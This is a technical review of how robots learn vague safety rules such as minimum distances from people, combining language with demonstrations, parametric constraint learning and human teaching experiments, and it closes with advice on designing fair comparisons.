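Two studies from October 2026 collected people's own words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 12 people watched a simulated arm's current path beside the desired one and typed corrections. The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each series of five corrections. The participants were explaining preferences that the researchers had given them. FLEX also discards part of what people say. It learns from "Stay even further away from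 the laptop" that the laptop matters, but not that the current distance is too small.

*The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) used demonstrations to collect 750 instructions. Fifty people each watched videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and wrote instructions in their own words. Collecting prohibitions the same way would require videos in which the robot avoids something, and viewers might disagree about what it was avoiding.

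## Demonstrations that fix the meaning of vague rule words

Once a robot has worked out that "stay away" refers to the laptop, it still has to decide how far away to keep. People rarely give a number and may not have one in mind. Someone who tells a robot to move slowly near her colleague would struggle to state a limit in metres per second, but she can guide the robot's arm past him at a speed she finds acceptable.

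### What to measure, and compared with what

To turn a vague word into something a robot can check, a learner has to choose a quantity, a comparison class and a threshold. For "close", the quantity is the distance between two points, and the learner must decide which two. The gap between a mug and a person's sleeve may be 30 centimetres smaller than the one between the robot's wrist and the person's chest. The comparison class is the group of cases the speaker has in mind. Half a metre is close for a forklift but ordinary for an arm that serves coffee, and a slow car is faster than any safe robot arm. The threshold is the value at which the word starts to apply within that class.

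The choice of threshold can greatly change a result. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) tests how a simulated robot arm responds to reworded instructions. In the paper, the arm "approached" a bowl if its gripper came within 10 centimetres of the bowl's reference point. In 150 runs of one task with made-up words in the instruction, the arm approached the non-target bowl 9 times. With a limit of 6 centimetres, the count would be 3, and with a limit of 15 centimetres, it would be 73.

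"Carefully" doesn't name a quantity at all. A learner can look for one by comparing how the same person does a job with and without the word. In this invented example, she carries a full mug across the desk twice:

| Quantity | Ordinary run | "Carefully" |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Greatest tilt of the mug | 15° | 5° |
| Height above the desk | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The demonstrator changed the mug's speed and tilt between her ordinary run and her careful one, but not its height, so "carefully" probably refers to speed and tilt. Her ordinary run is also the baseline for judging what counts as careful. If she then carries an empty mug carefully and lets it tilt, the limit on tilt applies only to full mugs.

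Some systems define vague words with numbers that a programmer chose. The instructions to the language model in *SUN* (2026), a robot-learning system, define "small clearance" as at least 0.10 metres and "large clearance" as at least 0.15. The prompt in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines changes relative to the robot's current behaviour. By default, a request for more speed doubles it. Phrases such as "a little" or "way too" make the change smaller or larger, up to a factor of about three, and the model can signal that a request needs clarification. Such numbers are easy to inspect, but they reflect the programmer's idea of "a little", which may not be the user's.

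### Three passes and a shortest path

Suppose the rule is "Keep your distance from people." A person guides a mobile robot past a colleague three times, and the robot's closest distances to the colleague are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 metres. Each time, the shortest path would have passed 0.1 metres from the colleague. Let d be the smallest distance the rule allows.

If all three demonstrations obeyed the rule, d is at most 0.4. The two wider passes do not lower this limit, because any threshold that permits 0.4 also permits 0.6 and 0.7. If the person left the shortest path because of the rule, d is more than 0.1. The candidate thresholds are therefore those above 0.1 metres and up to 0.4 metres.

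The learner can now show her a pass at 0.25 metres. If she accepts it, d is at most 0.25, and if she rejects it, d is more than 0.25. Either answer halves the interval. After n such questions, its width is

0.3 / 2ⁿ metres

Four questions narrow the range of candidate minimum distances to 1.9 centimetres. Until the learner has asked them, the robot can keep at least 0.4 metres away, which satisfies every remaining candidate.

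The lower limit depends on the assumption that she detoured because of the rule. If she was steering around a cable on the floor, nothing shows that 0.1 metres is too close, and assuming otherwise would make the robot somewhat too cautious. An error in the upper limit is more dangerous, and one careless demonstration can cause it, because the upper limit is the smallest demonstrated distance. If she let the robot drift to within 0.2 metres on a fourth pass, the learner would rule out every threshold above 0.2.

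We can't assume that she always took the shortest path the rule allowed, because no single threshold would then fit her passes. Her pass at 0.7 metres would mean that a shorter route at 0.5 was forbidden, but her pass at 0.4 shows that 0.5 is allowed. Either she sometimes left more room than she had to, or the distance she had to leave varied.

A Bayesian learner can allow for the extra room. If she chooses her distance uniformly at random between d and 1 metre, the probability density of each pass is 1/(1 − d), so the three passes together are (0.9/0.6)³, or about 3.4, times as probable if d is 0.4 as if it is close to 0.1. If all thresholds in the interval were equally likely beforehand, asking about a pass at 0.29 metres, slightly further out than the midpoint, splits the remaining probability evenly.

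### Fitting numbers to a known form

Three demonstrations narrowed the rule this far only because the learner already knew that the rule set a minimum distance. If it had judged each distance separately, evidence that 0.1 metres was too close would not have counted as evidence that 0.05 metres was too close.

Parametric constraint learning starts with a formula whose numbers are unknown. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) define the forbidden region as the states k where g(k, θ) ≤ 0, with θ as the unknown numbers. For a minimum-distance rule, g could be the distance minus θ. As in their earlier grid method, the learner keeps each θ that permits every demonstrated state and forbids at least one state in every trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective.

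A state is guaranteed safe or unsafe if every remaining θ classifies it the same way. A solver checks this by searching for a θ that fits the evidence but gives the opposite classification. In the example above, passes at 0.4 metres or more are guaranteed safe, passes at 0.1 metres or less are guaranteed unsafe, and passes in between could be either.

The method uses no language, so an engineer has to choose the form. A sentence such as "Keep your distance from people" could do part of that job. It names the quantity and makes clear that more of it is safer, which leaves only one number to learn from the demonstrations. DialogueSTL asks the user directly for missing time limits, but that works only when the user can state the number.

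In one test close to this example, a robot arm had to bring a cup to a person without spilling it or getting too close. The rule therefore limited the gripper's position and its angle in all three dimensions, which gave 12 unknown numbers. With seven computer-generated demonstrations, the learned limits matched the true ones almost exactly. A human demonstrator then recorded five more in virtual reality. Because these were less efficient, Chou and colleagues kept the 90 per cent margin they had used for people steering a simulated car. The learned limits were still close to the true ones, but less so than before. In another test, the rule capped how fast a simulated drone could rotate, and two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits. The researchers chose informative demonstrations, and the method needed more when they repeated a simpler test with random ones.

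The labels "guaranteed safe" and "guaranteed unsafe" are correct if the true rule has the assumed form and the trajectories that scored better than the demonstrations really were forbidden. An assumed form that is too simple can make the labels wrong, while one with more parameters than necessary keeps them correct but leaves more states unlabeled. Chou and colleagues showed the effect of too simple a form with a U-shaped forbidden region that the learner had to build from as few rectangles as possible. After two demonstrations, two rectangles fitted the evidence but also covered some safe space. The third demonstration forced the learner to add another rectangle, which removed the error.

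### What safe behaviour guarantees without a reason for the detour

If the learner does not know why the expert avoided easier paths, it has only the safe demonstrations to learn from. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* therefore confines the agent to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. These mixtures are safe under its assumption that the rule limits weighted sums of a behaviour's average features. No other behaviour is guaranteed to be safe, because for each one there is a possible rule that forbids it and still makes every demonstration the best available choice.

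If distance from the colleague is the only feature, the three passes guarantee that 0.4 to 0.7 metres is safe, but not 0.8, because the rule could have been to stay within 0.7 metres of him. The words "keep your distance" rule that out, so every distance from 0.4 metres up is safe, and the learner does not have to assume anything about why she detoured.

Average distance is a poor feature for this rule, though. A robot that passed the colleague at 0.1 metres on half its runs and at 0.9 metres on the rest would average 0.5 metres, which is inside the safe range. The proof does not cover this case because "too close" begins abruptly at the threshold, so it is not a weighted sum of distances. A better feature would be the time the robot spends within each distance of a person.

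The method needs many more demonstrations for the robot to perform as well as the rule allows. The experts must be nearly optimal, and together they must reach every corner of the safe set, where several limits meet. If the set has ten corners, the paper's formula requires 459 demonstrations by perfect experts for a 90 per cent chance that the robot loses no performance on a new task drawn from the same range.

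### Letting a model write the form

In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a video of a person or animal doing a task. The model must write formulas in signal temporal logic without filling in any numbers. Successful runs by the robot then determine how close counts as "Near", how much movement counts as "Displaced" and how long each step may take. This is useful because the video shows what has to happen, but its distances and timings suit a different body.

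The system sets the numbers using 70 per cent of the runs, tests them on the other 30 per cent, and discards any formula that the test runs do not support. Because all the runs were successful, this check can reveal a threshold that is too strict but not one that is too lax.

The formulas mostly describe how to complete a task, and the system turns them into rewards. One of the seven formulas for pushing a cube has the form of a constraint, requiring the cube to stay on its supporting surface throughout. Across four manipulation tasks, the trained robots succeeded at some point in 85.8 per cent of runs, compared with 81.5 per cent with the tasks' own reward and 65.0 per cent with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the whole reward as code. The three methods differ in more than their thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how much the measured thresholds helped.

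### Learning the link between sentences and behaviour

In all these methods, someone has to decide in advance what "Near" could refer to. A network can instead learn what such words refer to from many sentences paired with trajectories.

In an early example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers a simulated world, told them which object was dangerous, and asked them to warn a friend in their own words. For rules about distance, the workers also received a number, such as a minimum of 3 steps from lava. This produced 984 rules for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot.

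In the grid world, a network called the constraint interpreter took a rule and the agent's view of the 49 cells around it. It predicted which cells the rule made dangerous and how many times the agent could enter them. The researchers trained it by having an agent move at random and giving the network the correct answers. A second network used the predictions to choose actions. The researchers then tested the system on new rules, with different rewards. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods and had fewer violations, by a factor of up to 1.8.

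The published examples of distance rules give exact distances, such as "two steps or less" and "three feet". A student also removed any sentence that did not clearly describe what to avoid, which would probably have excluded rules that say "too close". Yang and colleagues mention "don't get too close to the TV" only as a future use.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, used no labels for individual cells. They collected trajectories from an agent that moved at random, and for each one, a program used templates to write a rule that the trajectory broke. The more than 200 rules covered distances, numbers of visits, forbidden sequences and loss of health points. Two networks convert the trajectory and the sentence into vectors. Training moves the vectors together if the trajectory breaks the rule and apart otherwise. The system reports a violation when the similarity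 of the vectors passes a threshold β.

This detector found 98 per cent of violations, but about one in five of its alarms was false. The researchers then used it to train agents with three existing algorithms, and compared the results with those from a correct, hand-coded check. Here are the percentages of runs in which the agents broke their rule:

| Training algorithm | Grid: hand-coded, learned | Simulated robot: hand-coded, learned |
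|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 61, 28 | 26, 19 |
| CPPO-PID | 40, 28 | 35, 11 |
| FOCOPS | 58, 48 | 41, 10 |

Agents trained with no constraint broke the rule in 88 per cent of runs on the grid and 32 per cent with the robot. The learned cost did better than the correct, hand-coded check because it came earlier. The check penalised the agent only when it broke the rule, while the learned cost rose as the agent came nearer to doing so, for example with each step onto lava that used up its allowance. When Dong and colleagues removed this early warning, the rate for PPO-Lagrangian on the grid went back up to 56 per cent. Even the best grid agents broke their rule in more than a quarter of runs.

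Here too, the example rules state their distances, as in "Maintain a safe distance of 0.25 from the hazard." To learn what "too close" means, the same networks would need trajectories that people had objected to, paired with what they said. The learned boundary would lie in the space of vectors, so nobody could read a distance from it directly. A tester could still find the distance by trying trajectories that pass at 10, 15 and 20 centimetres and noting where the alarms stop.

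*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs descriptions of 90 small tasks, such as "0.05 meters right of object one", with 20 expert demonstrations each. A computer controller, not a person, provided the demonstrations. A language model converts each description into a vector, and a second network converts the vector into weights for a cost function.

The system learns its constraint separately, using the parametric method of Chou and colleagues. The learner first fits the cost to demonstrations in open space, where no forbidden region affects the best path. It then infers the constraint from demonstrations that had to go around something. This is a practical way to separate what the expert wanted from what she had to avoid, although it requires two sets of demonstrations. The constraint's parameters are the same for every task, so "carefully" in a command could change the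 cost the robot minimises but not the limits it has to obey.

In 50 runs per task, the robot arm wiped a pan successfully 94 per cent of the time. NARRATE, an earlier system in which a language model writes the cost and constraints itself, had scored 62 per cent. The two were closer on stacking cubes (88 per cent against NARRATE's 92), arranging them in an L (60 against 58) and building a pyramid (80 against 76).

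In a further test, the arm had to open a drawer by a given distance after demonstrations of sideways movements between 4 and 12 centimetres. It opened the drawer 5.8 centimetres for "5cm" and 8.9 centimetres for "10cm". It refused "15cm" because the system rejects any description whose vector is too unlike those in its training examples. The errors occurred even though the commands contained exact numbers, and Rickenbach and colleagues suggest handling numbers separately from the rest of the sentence. The check that rejected "15cm" is also a useful safeguard for vague commands, but it compares only sentences, so it would accept a familiar command in an unfamiliar room.

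### When people draw the line in different places

In the example of the three passes, four questions narrowed the threshold to under 2 centimetres. That precision is misleading if the person has no exact threshold. She may reject 0.1 metres every time and accept 0.5 every time, but give different answers about 0.3 on different days. A smooth curve can describe this:

P(accepts a pass at x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − d)/s))

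Here d is the distance at which she is equally likely to accept or reject the pass, and s sets the width of the borderline zone. If d is 0.30 metres and s is 0.03, she accepts 16 per cent of passes at 0.25 metres and 84 per cent at 0.35. If the learner first shows her a pass at 0.25 metres and she accepts it, the halving method discards every threshold above 0.25 metres. Its final estimate will then be at least 5 centimetres too low, even though its stated margin of error is 2 centimetres.

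A learner that fits the curve accounts for all the thresholds and can choose a distance that she would almost always accept. For 95 per cent acceptance, that distance is 0.39 metres, nearly as far as her closest demonstration. More questions will locate the curve more accurately but will not make it steeper, because the borderline zone is part of what "close" means to her.

People differ over how close is too close, so the learner should estimate a separate threshold for each person and use the one for whoever it is passing. Suppose three members of a household demonstrate the rule, and the closest distances they accept are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. If the learner pools their demonstrations and looks for one threshold that permits them all, it will settle on 0.3 metres or less, which is too close for two of them. The demonstrator may not be the person the robot is passing, however. Someone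 who steers a robot past her colleague shows how much room she thinks he needs, and he may want more.

For strangers, the robot needs to estimate the probability that a given distance is acceptable. If visitors' thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 0.45 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a robot that stays 0.45 metres away will come too close to half of them. To satisfy 95 per cent, it has to stay 0.61 metres away. The robot can keep a distance that nearly everyone accepts in a wide room, but it may have to stop and ask in a narrow corridor.

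### When the right distance changes

The three passes at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 metres may have had different causes. Suppose the robot was moving at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second. The distances then match this rule exactly:

minimum distance = 0.3 + 0.5 × speed

A learner that assumes one fixed threshold would label a pass at 0.4 metres as guaranteed safe at any speed. If the rule depends on speed, that is wrong at 0.8 metres per second, where the person may require 0.7 metres. The guarantee fails because the assumed form is too simple, as Chou and colleagues warn in their theorem. A learner that allows for speed would be unsure about the fast pass. It could show her a distinguishing example of the robot passing at 0.5 metres and 0.8 metres per second, which the rule above forbids but every fixed threshold that fits the demonstrations permits.

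The required distance may also depend on whether the mug is full, whether the person is a child and how wide the corridor is. Each factor adds at least one unknown number, and a few demonstrations cannot determine them all. A sentence such as "Give people more room when you're moving fast" identifies which factor to include, and the learner can then estimate the numbers from the demonstrations.

### Cases that no example foresaw

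The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Measuring the skates would not settle the question, because the people who made the rule may never have considered them. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. It differs from ordinary vagueness, where the learner knows what to measure and is unsure only where to set the cutoff.

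The distance rule has the same problem. Suppose the colleague is behind a glass partition and the robot's route passes 0.2 metres from him. The route is fine if the rule is meant to prevent collisions, but it may not be if the rule is meant to avoid making people uncomfortable. Every demonstration took place in an open room and fits both purposes. If he reaches for his coffee, the robot can't put the mug in his hand without coming closer than the rule allows, yet nobody who gave the rule would want the robot to back away.

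A language model might estimate a 70 per cent chance that the rule covers people behind glass, but this is not much help, because the person who gave the rule may not have decided yet. When the robot asks, she has to decide, and her answer adds to the rule. The learner should store her answer with the circumstances, such as the glass and the distance, so that it does not treat the answer as permission to pass everyone at 0.2 metres.

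The robot must also recognise that it needs to ask. The parametric method can't detect this because glass is not one of the variables in the rule. It would label the pass as unsure only because of the distance, and a question about 0.2 metres in general would not settle whether the glass matters. A separate check could compare the scene with the demonstrations and flag anything relevant that is missing from them, such as a partition, a wheelchair or an outstretched hand. The robot could then show the person that particular scene. While it waits for her answer, it can keep 0.4 metres from the man behind the glass as well, if there is room.

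## Experiments on teaching by telling, showing or both

All the methods so far depend on how much a person can convey in words and how much in behaviour. Psychologists have measured this by having one person teach another a rule, with some teachers limited to written messages and others to demonstrations. Few experiments let anyone do both, so most show what each could contribute to a combination, not how well the combination works.

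### When the teacher sees something different

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, recruited people online and analysed results from 164 teacher–learner pairs and 111 people who played alone. The learner had 8 seconds to steer a robot on a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The objects lay in four groups, and the learner had time to reach only one group. Circles earned points and squares lost points, in amounts that depended on their colour, while triangles earned nothing. The learner saw the colours and shapes but not the values.

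The teacher could see every value. Between the ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the last round while the learner watched. Some teachers also saw the colours and shapes (full visibility). Others saw only the values (partial visibility), so they could not write "pink circles are good". These are the learners' average total scores:

| How the teacher taught | Full visibility | Partial visibility |
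|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone averaged 168 if they could see the values and 59 if they saw only the colours and shapes, as the learners did. Messages from teachers with partial visibility therefore brought no measurable benefit. One of these teachers wrote "top left corner is the best", which helps with only one layout. Demonstrators did not have this problem, because a teacher who steered towards the high numbers in one corner was also unknowingly steering towards pink circles on the learner's screen.

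The experiment covers only the case where the learner can see the relevant features and the teacher can't. With robots it is often the other way round. A person may steer around a rug that the robot's map shows as ordinary floor. The robot can still learn from her route which part of the floor to avoid, but it won't be able to adjust when someone moves the rug.

Messages were more precise when both people saw the colours and shapes. The researchers used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much the learner valued each colour, shape and combination. Only learners who had received messages from teachers with full visibility gave the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, about the right weight. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to value circles in general. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18 points, the learner can't tell that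 two were worth 8 each and one was worth 2.

Teachers communicated little about what to avoid. Demonstrators' own scores did not count, so they could have collected a bad object on purpose to show its penalty. Most played as well as they could, and the researchers found no clear strategy in the other demonstrations. Many message writers with full visibility named the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. If people teach constraints the same way, their words and demonstrations together may still leave out prohibitions.

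The comparison also favoured messages on time. Demonstrators had 8 seconds, while message writers could take as long as they liked.

### Rules that are hard to show

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether the advantage of words grows as the rule becomes more complicated. The objects now had three features: colour (pink or blue), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). This made eight kinds of object, each worth plus or minus one point. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "pink is good". An intermediate rule might be "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good". After ten rounds, the learners stated the value of each kind.

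Across 208 pairs, messages worked better than demonstrations on average. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the most complicated.

Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. With the intermediate rule above, a learner might conclude that all pink shapes are good and all blue ones are bad. This learner would collect hollow pink shapes, which lose points, and avoid hollow blue ones, which gain them. If the bad objects were forbidden, the learner would collect some forbidden objects and needlessly avoid some permitted ones.

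In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the features from some of the teachers. This made messages much less effective but hardly affected demonstrations. With the simplest rules, learners who received messages from these teachers still knew the rule by the end. But they scored fewer points before then than learners who watched demonstrations, which suggests they worked out the rule later.

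The participants also rated how difficult the game was. With intermediate rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found it hard to work out the rule from what they saw. When messages could refer to the features, both sides found the game easy.

Neither study tested demonstrations and language together. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues suggested starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting details in words. The 2023 paper mentions narrating a demonstration, which could help the teacher and learner agree on what the words refer to.

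### Agents that invent their own signals

People start these experiments with a shared language. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that started with no language. The teacher network received the value of every colour and shape, but not the set of three objects from which the student network then had to choose the best.

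The teacher network sent the student network ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 in one version, and two examples of the right choice in the other. Training rewarded both networks when the student chose well, so the symbols acquired meanings only through use. The researchers then tested the pair on new assignments of values to colours and shapes.

With three colours and three shapes, students learned more from examples. With four to six of each, they learned more from symbols, and their results with examples worsened as the number grew. Symbols also worked better when the teacher had little training. When the teacher was trained on only 5 per cent of the possible assignments, students performed at chance level with examples but well above it with symbols. In one of these runs the teacher used only two different messages, so each must have covered many assignments and might have meant something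 like "red and blue are good".

The result for the simplest task may not carry over to people. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result with symbols to overfitting, meaning the invented language worked for the assignments used in training but not for new ones. Three colours and three shapes allow only 3! × 3! = 36 assignments, of which about 29 were available for training, while four of each allow 576, of which about 461 were. A person and a robot that already understands English do not have to invent a language from so few examples.

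### People who used words and examples together

Experiments that combine telling and showing often don't test whether people learn a rule. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews studies in which people remembered spoken instructions better when they also saw someone perform the actions. The participants had to remember steps they had been told, so they had no rule to infer.

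In *Language and Experience* (2025), people learned video games by playing them, with or without written advice from another person. The advice reduced the median number of attempts they needed from 4 to 2.25. The players learned without demonstrations, but they could find out what was dangerous by touching it.

One player was falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous and avoided them completely for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. This is only one player in one game, but it illustrates a general problem. Anyone who obeys a false prohibition never gets the evidence that would correct it. A demonstration of someone walking safely through the green blocks would have supplied that evidence.

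The user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closer to teaching a robot a rule with both words and demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all the goals in advance: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. The robot's existing demonstrations left one goal unclear at a time, and the study tested two such goals. For each goal, each person gave three more demonstrations under each of three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, first performed the path it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

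| Result | No guidance | Robot performed its path | Robot named the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The first row shows the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the paths that the robot would choose. This reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The differences in workload, time and preference were small enough that they could be due to chance.

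However, in the third condition the learner also gave more weight to the named feature when interpreting the demonstrations, because the person had presumably paid attention to it. Without this weighting, the change in the third condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The sentence therefore seems to have helped mainly by changing how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. It also affected people's behaviour somewhat, since most reported concentrating on the named feature and their demonstrations varied more on the other features.

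The study also treated the goals as rewards rather than constraints, and it does not report how often the mug came too close to the laptop or a person.

Examples add little if they repeat what the words already convey. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested language models, not people, on written definitions with and without examples. The models recovered an average of 0.046 bits of information about each criterion from the definition alone and 0.048 bits with examples. For 131 of the 236 criteria, the selection procedure had kept no examples, so the two messages were identical. The procedure also chose examples that improved agreement with labels other models had assigned using the same definition, so these examples had little chance of correcting the definition or filling a gap in it.

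### Filters for unwanted comments

An experiment on content moderation comes closest to teaching prohibitions. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters that removed YouTube comments they didn't want to see. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers tested that person's filters against these labels. The participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, one for labelling examples, one for writing keyword rules and one for writing instructions for GPT-4 in ordinary English.

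Filters built from written instructions caught the largest share of unwanted comments. Their average recall was 20.5 percentage points higher than that of filters built from labelled examples and 23.2 points higher than that of filters built from keyword rules, but overall accuracy was almost identical for all three tools.

A rough calculation shows how recall could rise while accuracy stayed the same. On average, a participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, so raising recall by 20.5 points would catch about seven more of them. If accuracy did not change, the filter must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. With a constraint, an agent would similarly commit fewer violations but avoid more permitted actions, and the accuracy score would not show the difference.

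Participants rated labelling examples as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. Written instructions produced good filters fastest, reaching 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes on average, but people struggled to improve them after that. Many then combined the two methods unprompted by pasting comments into their instructions as examples, and four people used more than five. This did not always work, as one participant's filter still let through an unwanted comment they had pasted in.

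Wang and colleagues did not compare instructions with and without examples, so their results do not show how much the combination helped. Part of the difference between the tools' results may also come from the software, because the labelled examples trained a simple statistical classifier while GPT-4 interpreted the written instructions.

None of these experiments measured how often a robot broke the same prohibition after people taught it with words alone, with demonstrations alone, and with both.

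### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers often compare "language plus five demonstrations" with "five demonstrations". In the first condition, the learner gets more information and the person spends more time teaching. Suppose there are 256 candidate constraints. A demonstration or a yes/no answer takes 15 seconds and rules out half of the remaining candidates, while a sentence takes 30 seconds and rules out three-quarters.

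| Evidence | Teaching time | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 75 s | 8 |
| One sentence and five demonstrations | 105 s | 2 |
| Seven demonstrations | 105 s | 2 |
| One sentence and five yes/no answers | 105 s | 2 |

Combining words and demonstrations has an advantage of its own only if it beats both demonstrations alone and words alone when the teaching time is equal. The combination looks four times as good in the first two rows, but two more demonstrations would have done just as well, and so would words alone for the same amount of time.

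The sentence might contribute something that more demonstrations would not if people's demonstrations are repetitive. If the sixth and seventh demonstrations follow the same route as the first five, they may rule out nothing, leaving eight candidates. The removal tests of Janaka and L\*LM cannot settle this, because they take evidence away without replacing it. LtlTalk, however, did try a second demonstration in place of questions.

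Teaching time should include planning, typing, answering questions and correcting mistakes. Researchers should report effort separately, because 15 minutes of labelling may be less tiring than 15 minutes of writing.

All the groups must teach the same rule to the same learner. If the researchers tell participants "keep drinks away from laptops", people in the language group can repeat the sentence, which makes language look more effective than it is. Sumers and colleagues avoided this by showing teachers the value of each object and leaving them to put the rule into words. With a robot, the researchers could show participants pictures of acceptable and unacceptable paths.

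Simulated users are useful for running thousands of tests and for checking whether a learner works when every answer is correct. A comparison of teaching methods also needs real people, because they make mistakes that simulated users don't, such as forgetting an exception, using "left" from the wrong point of view or misunderstanding what the robot has learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people who watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

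The test should use new situations. Moving the laptop would show whether the robot has only learned to keep to one side of the desk. Replacing the laptop with a phone would test whether its rule is too broad, and replacing the coffee with water would test whether its rule is too narrow.

Finally, researchers should count violations and needless caution separately. A robot that never moves commits no violations, so the test must include routes that look risky but are allowed. The test must also give the robot enough chances to break the rule. If a robot completes 50 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a violation.
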